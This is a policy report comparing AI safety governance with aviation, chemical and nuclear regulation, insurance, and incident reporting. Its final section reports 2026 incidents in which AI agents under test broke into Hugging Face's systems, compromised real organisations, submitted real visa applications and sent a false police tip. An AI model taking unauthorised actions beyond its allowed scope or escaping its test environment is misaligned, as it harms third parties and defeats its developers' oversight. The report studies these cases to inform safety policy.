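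Officials at the US mine safety regulator told GAO that a deadline for one hazard can also make other hazards a lower priority. Other hazards also became a lower priority at OSHA when it concentrated its staff on ergonomics, even though Congress had set no deadline.

### Borrowing rules that industry has already written

Existing guidance saves a regulator time. OSHA could draw on industry's documents for its PSM rule, and it took 19 months to get from the proposed rule to the final one, compared with an average of 39 months for all 58 standards. The FAA also had a published equipment standard to use for TCAS.

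OSHA had once been able to adopt industry's voluntary standards much more quickly. The law that created the agency required it to adopt existing national consensus standards, which industry bodies agree on, within two years and without following its normal procedures. OSHA based hundreds of requirements on about 200 of these standards.

Most of those requirements have never changed, although industry has since revised many of the standards they were based on. GAO reports that an employer who follows the latest industry standard may now be breaking OSHA's rules, which can discourage firms from modernising. The PSM rule mostly avoids this problem by referring to good engineering practice in general.

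OSHA later tried to update its limits for hundreds of air contaminants in a single rule. The rule took about 15 months, the shortest time of all 58 standards, but a federal court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. OSHA officials said the decision discouraged them from combining standards this way again.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who starts with a list of safety rules and looks for earlier accidents will usually find some, especially in aviation, where crashes are public and well investigated. Birkland concedes that researchers can judge a disaster's influence only by what happens afterwards.

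The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how misleading this can be. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the old pro-nuclear alliance in Washington had broken up by 1974, about five years before the accident, and that civilian nuclear power was already "for all practical purposes, dead". Yet many people believe the accident caused the collapse of the US nuclear power industry.

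Some disasters led to no rule even when investigators had already recommended one. In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, recommended that OSHA regulate combustible dust. In 2008 sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 people. Iron dust explosions at a plant in Gallatin, Tennessee, killed five more in 2011. By the spring of 2012 OSHA still had no general standard on combustible dust. If it had issued one in 2009, the Savannah explosion would now look like a clear example of an accident that prompted a rule.

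Governments have also made many safety rules without a disaster to prompt them. OSHA has regulated needle injuries, which harm health workers one at a time, and asbestos and benzene, which take years to cause disease. California's 2025 law on AI safety frameworks is a more recent example.

OSHA's figures also offer little evidence that sudden accidents speed up rulemaking. Its health standards, which mostly address slow harms, took an average of about six years and four months, while its safety standards, which cover hazards like falls and machinery, took about eight and a half years. Deadlines may explain part of the difference, since Congress or the courts had set a time frame for six of the 23 health standards but only three of the 35 safety standards.

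The four midair collisions are stronger evidence than most success stories because three of them produced no mandate. They suggest that a disaster has the most effect when a remedy is almost ready. But the Washington collision shows that a ready remedy is not always enough, even after many deaths and 17 recommendations supporting it.

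## Did insurers drive any of these changes, and could they do so for AI?

Insurers probably played at most a supporting part in making the four older practices standard, since accidents, regulators and the firms themselves account for the main steps. They did more for fire safety and nuclear power. In the first half of 2026, many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The cover available to companies building the largest models was also far smaller than the claims against them.

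### How an insurer can make a client safer

Insurance can make a firm less careful because the insurer pays for part of any damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. An insurer therefore improves safety only if it reduces carelessness by more than its coverage increases it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the main tools insurers can use to reduce risk. They can inspect clients, charge riskier clients more, make clients pay the first part of each loss, or refuse to cover those who lack a given precaution. They can also fund research or lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers ran crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory. In one study Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than other drivers, and then became 30% safer.

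Insurers want fewer accidents, even though accidents are why people buy insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident it prevents before renewal. Lower losses also let it charge less than its competitors. A mutual insurer has the simplest motive, because its policyholders own it.

Premiums can encourage safety only if the insurer can tell safe clients from dangerous ones. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of an accident costing $50 million. Its insurer must charge at least $1 million a year to cover the expected loss. A safeguard that halves the chance of an accident should cut the premium by $500,000, which may be enough to pay for the safeguard. But the insurer needs records of past losses to know how well the safeguard works, and some way to check that the firm uses it. If the insurer sets premiums by revenue instead, the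 safeguard won't lower the firm's premium.

The losses also must not all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $20 million. If all 1,000 firms rely on one product that might fail, it could pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion in a single year. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive that year.

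Finally, the client has to expect to pay for the harm it does. A comment in Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes this point in disputing a state report's suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their own costs. A company that nobody can successfully sue has little liability to insure. Even where liability is strict enough, an insurer can sometimes save more by making its clients harder to sue than by making them safer.

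### Insurers and the four older practices

Insurers could hardly have insisted on TCAS before the first commercial units entered service in 1990, and by then Congress had already made it compulsory. They could have rewarded airlines for crew training (CRM) much earlier, but they would have had the same difficulty as the FAA. Accidents were too rare to show which courses worked, and therefore how large a discount a good course deserved.

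*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that aviation's daily discipline comes more from insurers' conditions than from statute, but gives no evidence for this. The claim might hold for small private operators, but it poorly describes how TCAS and CRM became compulsory for airlines.

Insurers had a better opportunity in the chemical industry. An explosion does its damage immediately, and property insurers commonly send engineers to survey large plants. A surveyor who asked to see a hazard study would have given managers another reason to do a HAZOP. This pressure could have existed without leaving much evidence in OSHA's rulemaking record. But property insurers are mainly concerned with the plant itself, and the worst losses at Bhopal were outside it.

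Liability insurers, who pay for harm their customers cause to others, were badly placed to take the lead after Bhopal because the US liability insurance market had virtually collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. Trout draws two lessons from research on the collapse. Insurers need the law to change slowly enough for them to predict what courts will award, and they struggle when harm takes decades to appear. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s, for example, led to mass lawsuits much later. By then the careless firm may no longer exist, and a higher premium comes too late to change anyone's behaviour.

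### Boilers, fires and reactors

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together, so a factory owner who wanted coverage had to let an engineer examine the boiler. This worked for the insurer because boilers exploded often enough to provide data, inspectors could find corrosion, and one explosion did not cause others elsewhere.

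Fire insurers went further and wrote the standards. In 1896 they founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose model codes serve as shared guidance and become a legal duty only when a state or town adopts them. According to CSIS, governments almost always do. Insurers then grade how strictly each community enforces the code and set their prices accordingly.

Nuclear power is a more useful comparison for frontier AI, because reactor accidents are rare and potentially enormous. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the owners of US reactors to carry liability insurance and backed it with a government guarantee. Insurers pooled their money in an association now called American Nuclear Insurers. Its engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. Their ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index, which is normally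 private.

The utilities also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. It made membership of the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a condition of cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators on how they manage risk, not only on whether they meet the minimum rules.

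The insurers also seem to have been good at estimating the danger. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once per 400 years of operation, while the government's estimate at the time was once per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' figure had been more accurate. Their higher estimate may partly reflect ordinary caution, since insurers make money by overestimating a risk and can go bankrupt by underestimating it.

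However, nuclear insurers have never covered the full cost of a meltdown. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957. The federal regulator inspects the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers improved safety.

### Can insurers regulate faster than governments?

The best-known case for relying on insurers is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), in which the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers are sometimes better than governments at gathering the information needed to set safety standards, and could create better incentives. Insurers can also move quickly, because they can change a business policy's conditions at each renewal, usually every year, whereas OSHA took nearly eight years on average to issue a standard. A Jotwell review of the article describes competition as the key to insurers' motivation, since government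 regulators have no competitors.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the leading sceptics of the idea that insurers make industries safer. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have failed to coordinate, charged too little in order to win customers, and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. If an insurer only offsets the carelessness its own policies cause, it hasn't made the industry safer.

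Cyber insurance is the best test of the two views, because the technology changed fast and governments deliberately left much of the work to insurers. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Lawsuits followed, and companies bought insurance to pay for them. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand this market. The department hoped insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

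*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why this mostly didn't happen. Many attacks went unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so past losses were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting prices by revenue and industry, so companies with better security paid about the same as others. In 2022, ten years after the meeting, Congress passed a law to have the government collect data on attacks.

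Insurers did make money, but pricing a whole market well enough to stay solvent is much easier than working out which clients are careless. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only about 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premiums that year. Claims then rose sharply around 2020. Trout blames the move to working from home during the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff see the rise as proof of how little insurers understood ransomware. Either way, insurers had not expected it, but they raised their prices and recovered.

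There is some evidence that insurers did drive change. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s, which is plausible because it is one of the easiest protections to ask about. CSIS first claims that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like, but later accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that those requirements were shallow and poorly enforced. The later passage has better support. Cyber insurers could spread a simple precaution that a client either had or lacked, but they were much worse at judging whether it worked.

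### The retreat from "silent AI"

Most business policies in force in 2026 did not mention AI, so they often covered it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover. They had neither priced the risk nor asked clients how they managed it. In a July 2026 report, the specialist AI insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and several partners estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover.

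In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy language that many US insurers use, made standard wording for excluding generative AI available. There are three forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. Another excludes only defamation and similar harms, and the third excludes only injury and damage under product cover. In July, ISO's parent company confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

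More than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions in 2026. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows insurers to use an exclusion but does not require it, and AIG, for example, had no plans to use its own. In July, one of the ISO form's drafters did not know how many insurers were adopting it, and the number may not be clear until enough policies come up for renewal.

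CSIS supports its account of a retreat with a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table adapts a 2023 analysis by the insurance broker Aon, done before the new forms existed. Many of the exclusions also just reflect how insurers divide risks among policies. For example, a policy against employment claims would not normally cover patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved.

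A company's insurance policies may start to leave gaps in coverage. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* gives the example of an AI hiring tool that discriminates against applicants. The employer's technology policy may not cover this because it is an employment matter, while its employment policy may exclude AI.

Exclusions do little to make AI safer, because they don't reward clients for taking precautions. The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed wording that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company that tests its systems thoroughly would lose the same cover as one that doesn't. Some firms might use AI less, which would prevent some harm, but this wouldn't show anyone which precautions work.

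### Is AI insurable?

CSIS explains the retreat with a test that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. It has nine criteria:

| Group | Criterion | What an insurer wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actuarial | Randomness | Losses that happen by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can afford |
| Actuarial | Average loss | A moderate cost for a typical claim |
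| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the odds |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Clients who do not know far more about the risk than the insurer |
| Market | Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that clients can pay |
| Market | Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover that society finds acceptable |
| Societal | Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows and defines clearly |

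CSIS gives two versions of the result. In its summary, generative AI fails three of the nine criteria, is under strain on five and passes one. In a later list of key judgements, it still fails three, but loss frequency replaces average loss as one of them, and it is at risk on the other six.

The original assessment came from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank. The summary of *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) singles out the maximum loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS names the same three in its detailed discussion of the results, so that list is probably the right one. In the full report, the Geneva Association (2025) expects losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term. It also calls its ratings "inherently subjective", so the exact count matters less than the reasons behind them.

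The average loss is hard to estimate because AI failures vary so much. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed a customer, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The maximum loss could be very large because thousands of businesses use the same few models, and 1,000 firms rely on one product. There is also information asymmetry, since an insurer often cannot tell which models a client uses, or for what. The firms most eager for cover may also be the riskiest. In a survey of 600 business insurance customers, those that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for it.

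The Geneva Association assessed ordinary businesses that use generative AI, and its examples are mostly false output, copyright claims and fraud. It did not consider whether an insurer could cover a developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon. There is even less data on that risk, and the worst-case loss is much larger.

Abraham, one of the sceptics about insurers as regulators, and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. They may well be right about ordinary business risks, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and cyber insurers never learned to inspect their clients properly.

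### What insurers will cover

A few specialists already sell AI cover with conditions. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if a model's error rate rises above an agreed level, and it has to examine the system to choose that level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client for errors and false output, and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC requires clients to meet its own standard for AI agents and has outsiders test the agents every quarter. This arrangement is the closest thing in AI to the old boiler inspection, although the market is still tiny.

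These insurers find it much easier to cover a company that controls its own model. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for firms that develop or deploy their own models. That left out firms that use services such as ChatGPT, as most businesses do.

Frontier developers need far more cover than specialist insurers can offer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can help a company plan for losses, but it adds no outside inspector, and the money at risk still belongs to the parent's owners.

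Developers also pass some of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. Other developers offer similar terms. Schwarcz and Wolff point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that California's SB 53, unlike the bill the governor had vetoed, does not focus on making developers liable for harm. Developers have less reason to accept an insurer's conditions when they expect to pay less for harm.

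### Compulsory cover and a government backstop

Trout thinks insurers could still make frontier AI safer, but only if governments intervene. Trout proposes requiring the few largest developers to carry a lot of cover for specific catastrophic risks, and barring them from using captive insurers to meet the requirement. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual insurer, which could pay for safety research that benefits all of them but that none wants to fund for its competitors. Members would also have reason to watch each other, since a disaster at one developer could ruin the others' reputations. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from such a law, though the company did not fund the research.

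Schwarcz and Wolff draw the opposite conclusion and want governments to directly require audits, tests and reports of harm. Their argument is strongest for the many businesses that use AI, where an insurer would have to judge thousands of different systems cheaply. It is weaker for the handful of companies that develop AI. A mutual insurer with five or ten developers as members could afford to keep engineers at each one, as nuclear insurers could afford to inspect every reactor. It would still have to find people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and many of those people work for the developers.

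A harder problem is that insurers can only price dangers they have thought of. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices so steeply that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest losses.

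Several proposals would create a similar backstop for AI before a disaster. AIUC and its partners, who included researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, suggested three layers of coverage. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS supports this arrangement because developers would lose their own money first. It prefers the model used for nuclear accidents to the one used for terrorism, which critics say works as a subsidy. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, also promotes licensed outside verifiers whose reports insurers could use.

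CSIS also warns against copying the nuclear scheme too closely, because the US has about a hundred reactors in known places, whereas AI models run inside many businesses. That difference matters less if the law covers only developers. But Congress would still have to define an AI catastrophe, and such definitions can be disputed for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the attack was an act of war, which Merck's policies excluded. They settled the roughly $1.4 billion dispute more than six years after the attack.

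The nuclear precedent would also be politically hard to repeat for AI. Utilities largely refused to build reactors until they could get affordable insurance, so Congress could attach conditions to it. The largest AI developers have gone ahead without such insurance.

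## What happens after an AI incident, compared with an air crash or a chemical explosion?

After a fatal air crash in the United States, the law specifies whom the airline must notify, who investigates and who must respond to the findings. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, in July 2026, OpenAI decided most of these things itself. That breach and similar incidents led to voluntary guidance, a series of bills and a federal demand for disclosure, but by early December they had not led to any federal duty with a stated penalty.

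### How a crash becomes a recommendation

An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident, and preserve the wreckage and recordings until investigators take over. It must also report some events that hurt nobody, such as a failure of the flight controls. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board alone decides the probable cause and publishes it. Courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in a damages claim, so companies have less reason to withhold information.

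The board then makes recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must answer those sent to the department. Investigators find causes much faster than regulators change rules. The NTSB published its findings on the Portland crash the year after it happened, but the FAA took another 16 years to require crew training. The FAA can also leave a recommendation unimplemented indefinitely, as it did with ADS-B In before the Washington collision.

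Congress copied aviation's approach to accident investigation in 1990, when it created the Chemical Safety Board in the same law that ordered OSHA to issue its process safety rule. The board investigates serious chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone or write safety standards. OSHA and EPA must respond to its recommendations within 180 days. The board did not open until 1998, and it did not require companies to report serious releases to it until 2020, when it issued a court-ordered rule giving them eight hours to do so.

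### The warning that did not reach TWA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the pilots at TWA.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 so that safety warnings would reach everybody. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports through what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may phone for details, then remove anything that identifies the person and add the account to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they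 alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Somebody who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how often a mistake happens. It is much more useful for learning that a mistake can happen, which is what TWA's pilots needed to know.

The chemical industry has stricter rules but shares less of what it learns. The process safety rule requires plants to investigate near misses as well as actual releases, but the reports stay with the company. If a valve fails at one plant, a competitor that uses the same valve may never hear about it.

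### The breach of Hugging Face

The behaviour behind the breach first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Airline staff who saw two months of warning signs like these would probably have filed several near-miss reports before an accident.

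Hugging Face investigated first. Usage restrictions on commercial AI models hindered its forensic work, so its staff analysed the attack with an open-weight model that they ran themselves. The Record doubts whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without this work. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters, and promised to investigate alongside it.

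OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26, about six weeks after the attack peaked, whereas final NTSB reports usually take a year or more. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the agents did not behave as intended) as of security. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also published an independent investigation, according to *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) by IANS, a cybersecurity research firm. IANS advisers thought OpenAI's report left open what standards and controls the rest of the industry should adopt.

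Most industries would not volunteer for an outside investigation like this one. But METR and Redwood had no legal powers, so they could report their findings but not demand records they hadn't been given. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, notes that AI companies control the scope, terms and time frame of such work.

OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely. These were the company's own changes and did not bind other developers.

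The lesson did spread quickly to one competitor. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, less than three weeks after the peak of the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike United and TWA in 1974, AI developers can search their records for near misses that nobody noticed at the time, if they have kept those records and choose to look.

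### Visa forms and a police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on live websites during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The copy did not load, so the model used the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

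Anthropic had told the State Department the day before. Its public report did not name the affected systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic made the findings in its own investigation and responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, almost all of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip. When OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency in June, part of the delay came after the company knew. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it told the government only on September 10, in a message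 to a general email inbox.

A reporting deadline usually starts when the company discovers an incident. A deadline might have sped up the message to Australia, but it would have made little difference in Philadelphia, where the weakness was in monitoring. Airlines seldom have this problem because they usually learn of a crash without having to search for it.

The table compares the two main AI cases with what normally follows a serious accident in the older industries.

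| Step | US air crash | US chemical explosion | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's live-website cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | To the NTSB, immediately | To the Chemical Safety Board, within eight hours | OpenAI notified EU authorities; California did not require a report | Anthropic told the State Department and the Philadelphia police |
| Investigator | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board, for cases it takes up | Hugging Face, OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research | Anthropic |
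| Legal powers | Subpoena | Subpoena | None for METR and Redwood | None |
| Publication | Evidence and probable cause | Findings and causes | Company report and outside investigation | Company report |
| Duty to answer recommendations | Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days | OSHA and EPA, within 180 days | Nobody | Nobody |

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law defines a catastrophe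 as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. The visa applications hurt nobody either. A rule that covered only incidents with injuries would also have excluded the United crew's narrow escape in 1974.

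OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. But GovAI found that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. Other developers may therefore repeat the mistake even if the authorities learn what happened.

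One reasonable argument for a high threshold is that AI agents often do things nobody asked for, and an office that received a report on each one would soon stop reading them. Regulators could avoid this by sorting incidents by severity, so that companies record the trivial ones, report the serious ones and face an outside investigation only after the worst. GovAI recommends independent investigation only for "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. It would extend reporting to near misses and to models still in training, testing or internal use. It would also specify which data companies must keep, require them to plan repairs, and have someone check that they made the repairs.

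Some earlier proposals would have missed both of the main 2026 cases, which began in companies' own tests. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared frontier AI with aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, and called for compulsory incident reporting after a model's deployment. In 2025 it was sensible to expect trouble at that stage.

AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have a private agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous new capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) could not establish how the companies were using the agreement. The agreement's categories fit an outsider attacking a model better than a model leaving its test environment.

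### What governments did next

| Date in 2026 | Response | Status in early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Bill |
| September | California executive order on AI safety | In force, but directed at state agencies |
| September | Senator Ed Markey's bill for an AI investigations board | Bill |
| October | Federal task force's demand that developers disclose incidents | Described as an obligation, with no stated penalty |
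| October | Federal guidance on managing AI incidents | Voluntary |
| November | SAFE AI Act, on safety frameworks and outside research | Outline of a bill |
| November | Bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board | Bill |
| November | California proposals on standards, oversight and shutdown | Recommendations |

The disclosure demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced on October 4. On October 9, the day Anthropic published its report, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). It called this a national security obligation, but its statement did not say how the obligation would be enforced. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task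 force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

A developer that ignored the demand would face no stated consequence, so the demand is not yet a mandate like the FAA's or OSHA's. Companies may well comply anyway, because few would want to explain to the White House why they had hidden a breach.

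More detailed federal guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting and stopping them, recovering and reporting. For example, it recommends that developers preserve evidence and strengthen their controls before an agent resumes work.

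The guidance's definitions may prove more useful than the practices. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agent was following instructions, so the guidance does not treat the action as the main cause. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

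Both of the main 2026 cases would probably count under these definitions, and the warning signs at OpenAI in May might too. The voluntary guidance is therefore broader than California's binding law. Crew resource management was also voluntary before the FAA made it compulsory.

California's plans go further than its current requirements for developers. In September, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts and ordered state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws help build a supply of qualified independent assessors, which any compulsory testing would need.

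The proposals followed on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their successors without human input.

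These measures would remove much of the discretion that SB 53 leaves to developers. None of them is law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to enact them.

### Should AI have its own crash investigator?

In March 2024, before these incidents, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed mandatory reporting of specified incidents, voluntary reporting of others and a channel for reports from the public. The brief's summary, published by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, also recommended an independent agency to investigate significant cases. In September 2026, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts were again calling for a federal investigator.

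Markey's bill would create a five-member board. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and forensic specialists. It would study near misses as well as completed attacks, without assigning legal fault. Markey argues that companies have little incentive to disclose their failures and that the public has been "learning critical details piecemeal".

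The board's reviews would cover attacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. That may leave out the Hugging Face breach, since Hugging Face is a private company that hosts software. The visa applications did reach a federal website, but they were not really an attack. Congress would need to widen the definition for the board to investigate the cases that inspired it.

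Republicans and industry groups prefer to start with existing law. At a House hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison asked how useful a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, said the incidents could be traced to human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He thought the law could hold those people to a standard of reasonable care.

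Chilson is right about the human decisions, but air crashes involve them too, and aviation has both lawsuits and the NTSB. A court decides whether one company owes another money, while an investigator can examine why four companies made the same mistake. Existing criminal law also fits these cases badly. The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and in many of the reported cases no human had asked the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable.

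Burlison's objection applies more strongly to detailed technical rules than to an investigator. An investigator examines models that have just failed, so it doesn't have to predict what models will look like in three years.

A more awkward problem is getting companies to report candidly. Hoefer points out that a frank report on which safeguards failed, and when engineers knew about it, would help other developers but also anyone suing or prosecuting the company. Hawley's proposal would make this worse by giving staff a reason to write down as little as possible. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and honestly.

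Aviation's way of protecting people who report incidents may not transfer easily to AI. NASA can keep a pilot who files a report anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build frontier models, so many readers could guess which one an anonymous report described. The AI industry may have to rely more on limiting how regulators and courts can use a report than on concealing who wrote it.

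An AI board would also have no equivalent of the FAA to receive its recommendations, so its findings could end up as advice to the companies and Congress. Even a regulator can go years without carrying out such advice, as OSHA did with the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation on combustible dust.

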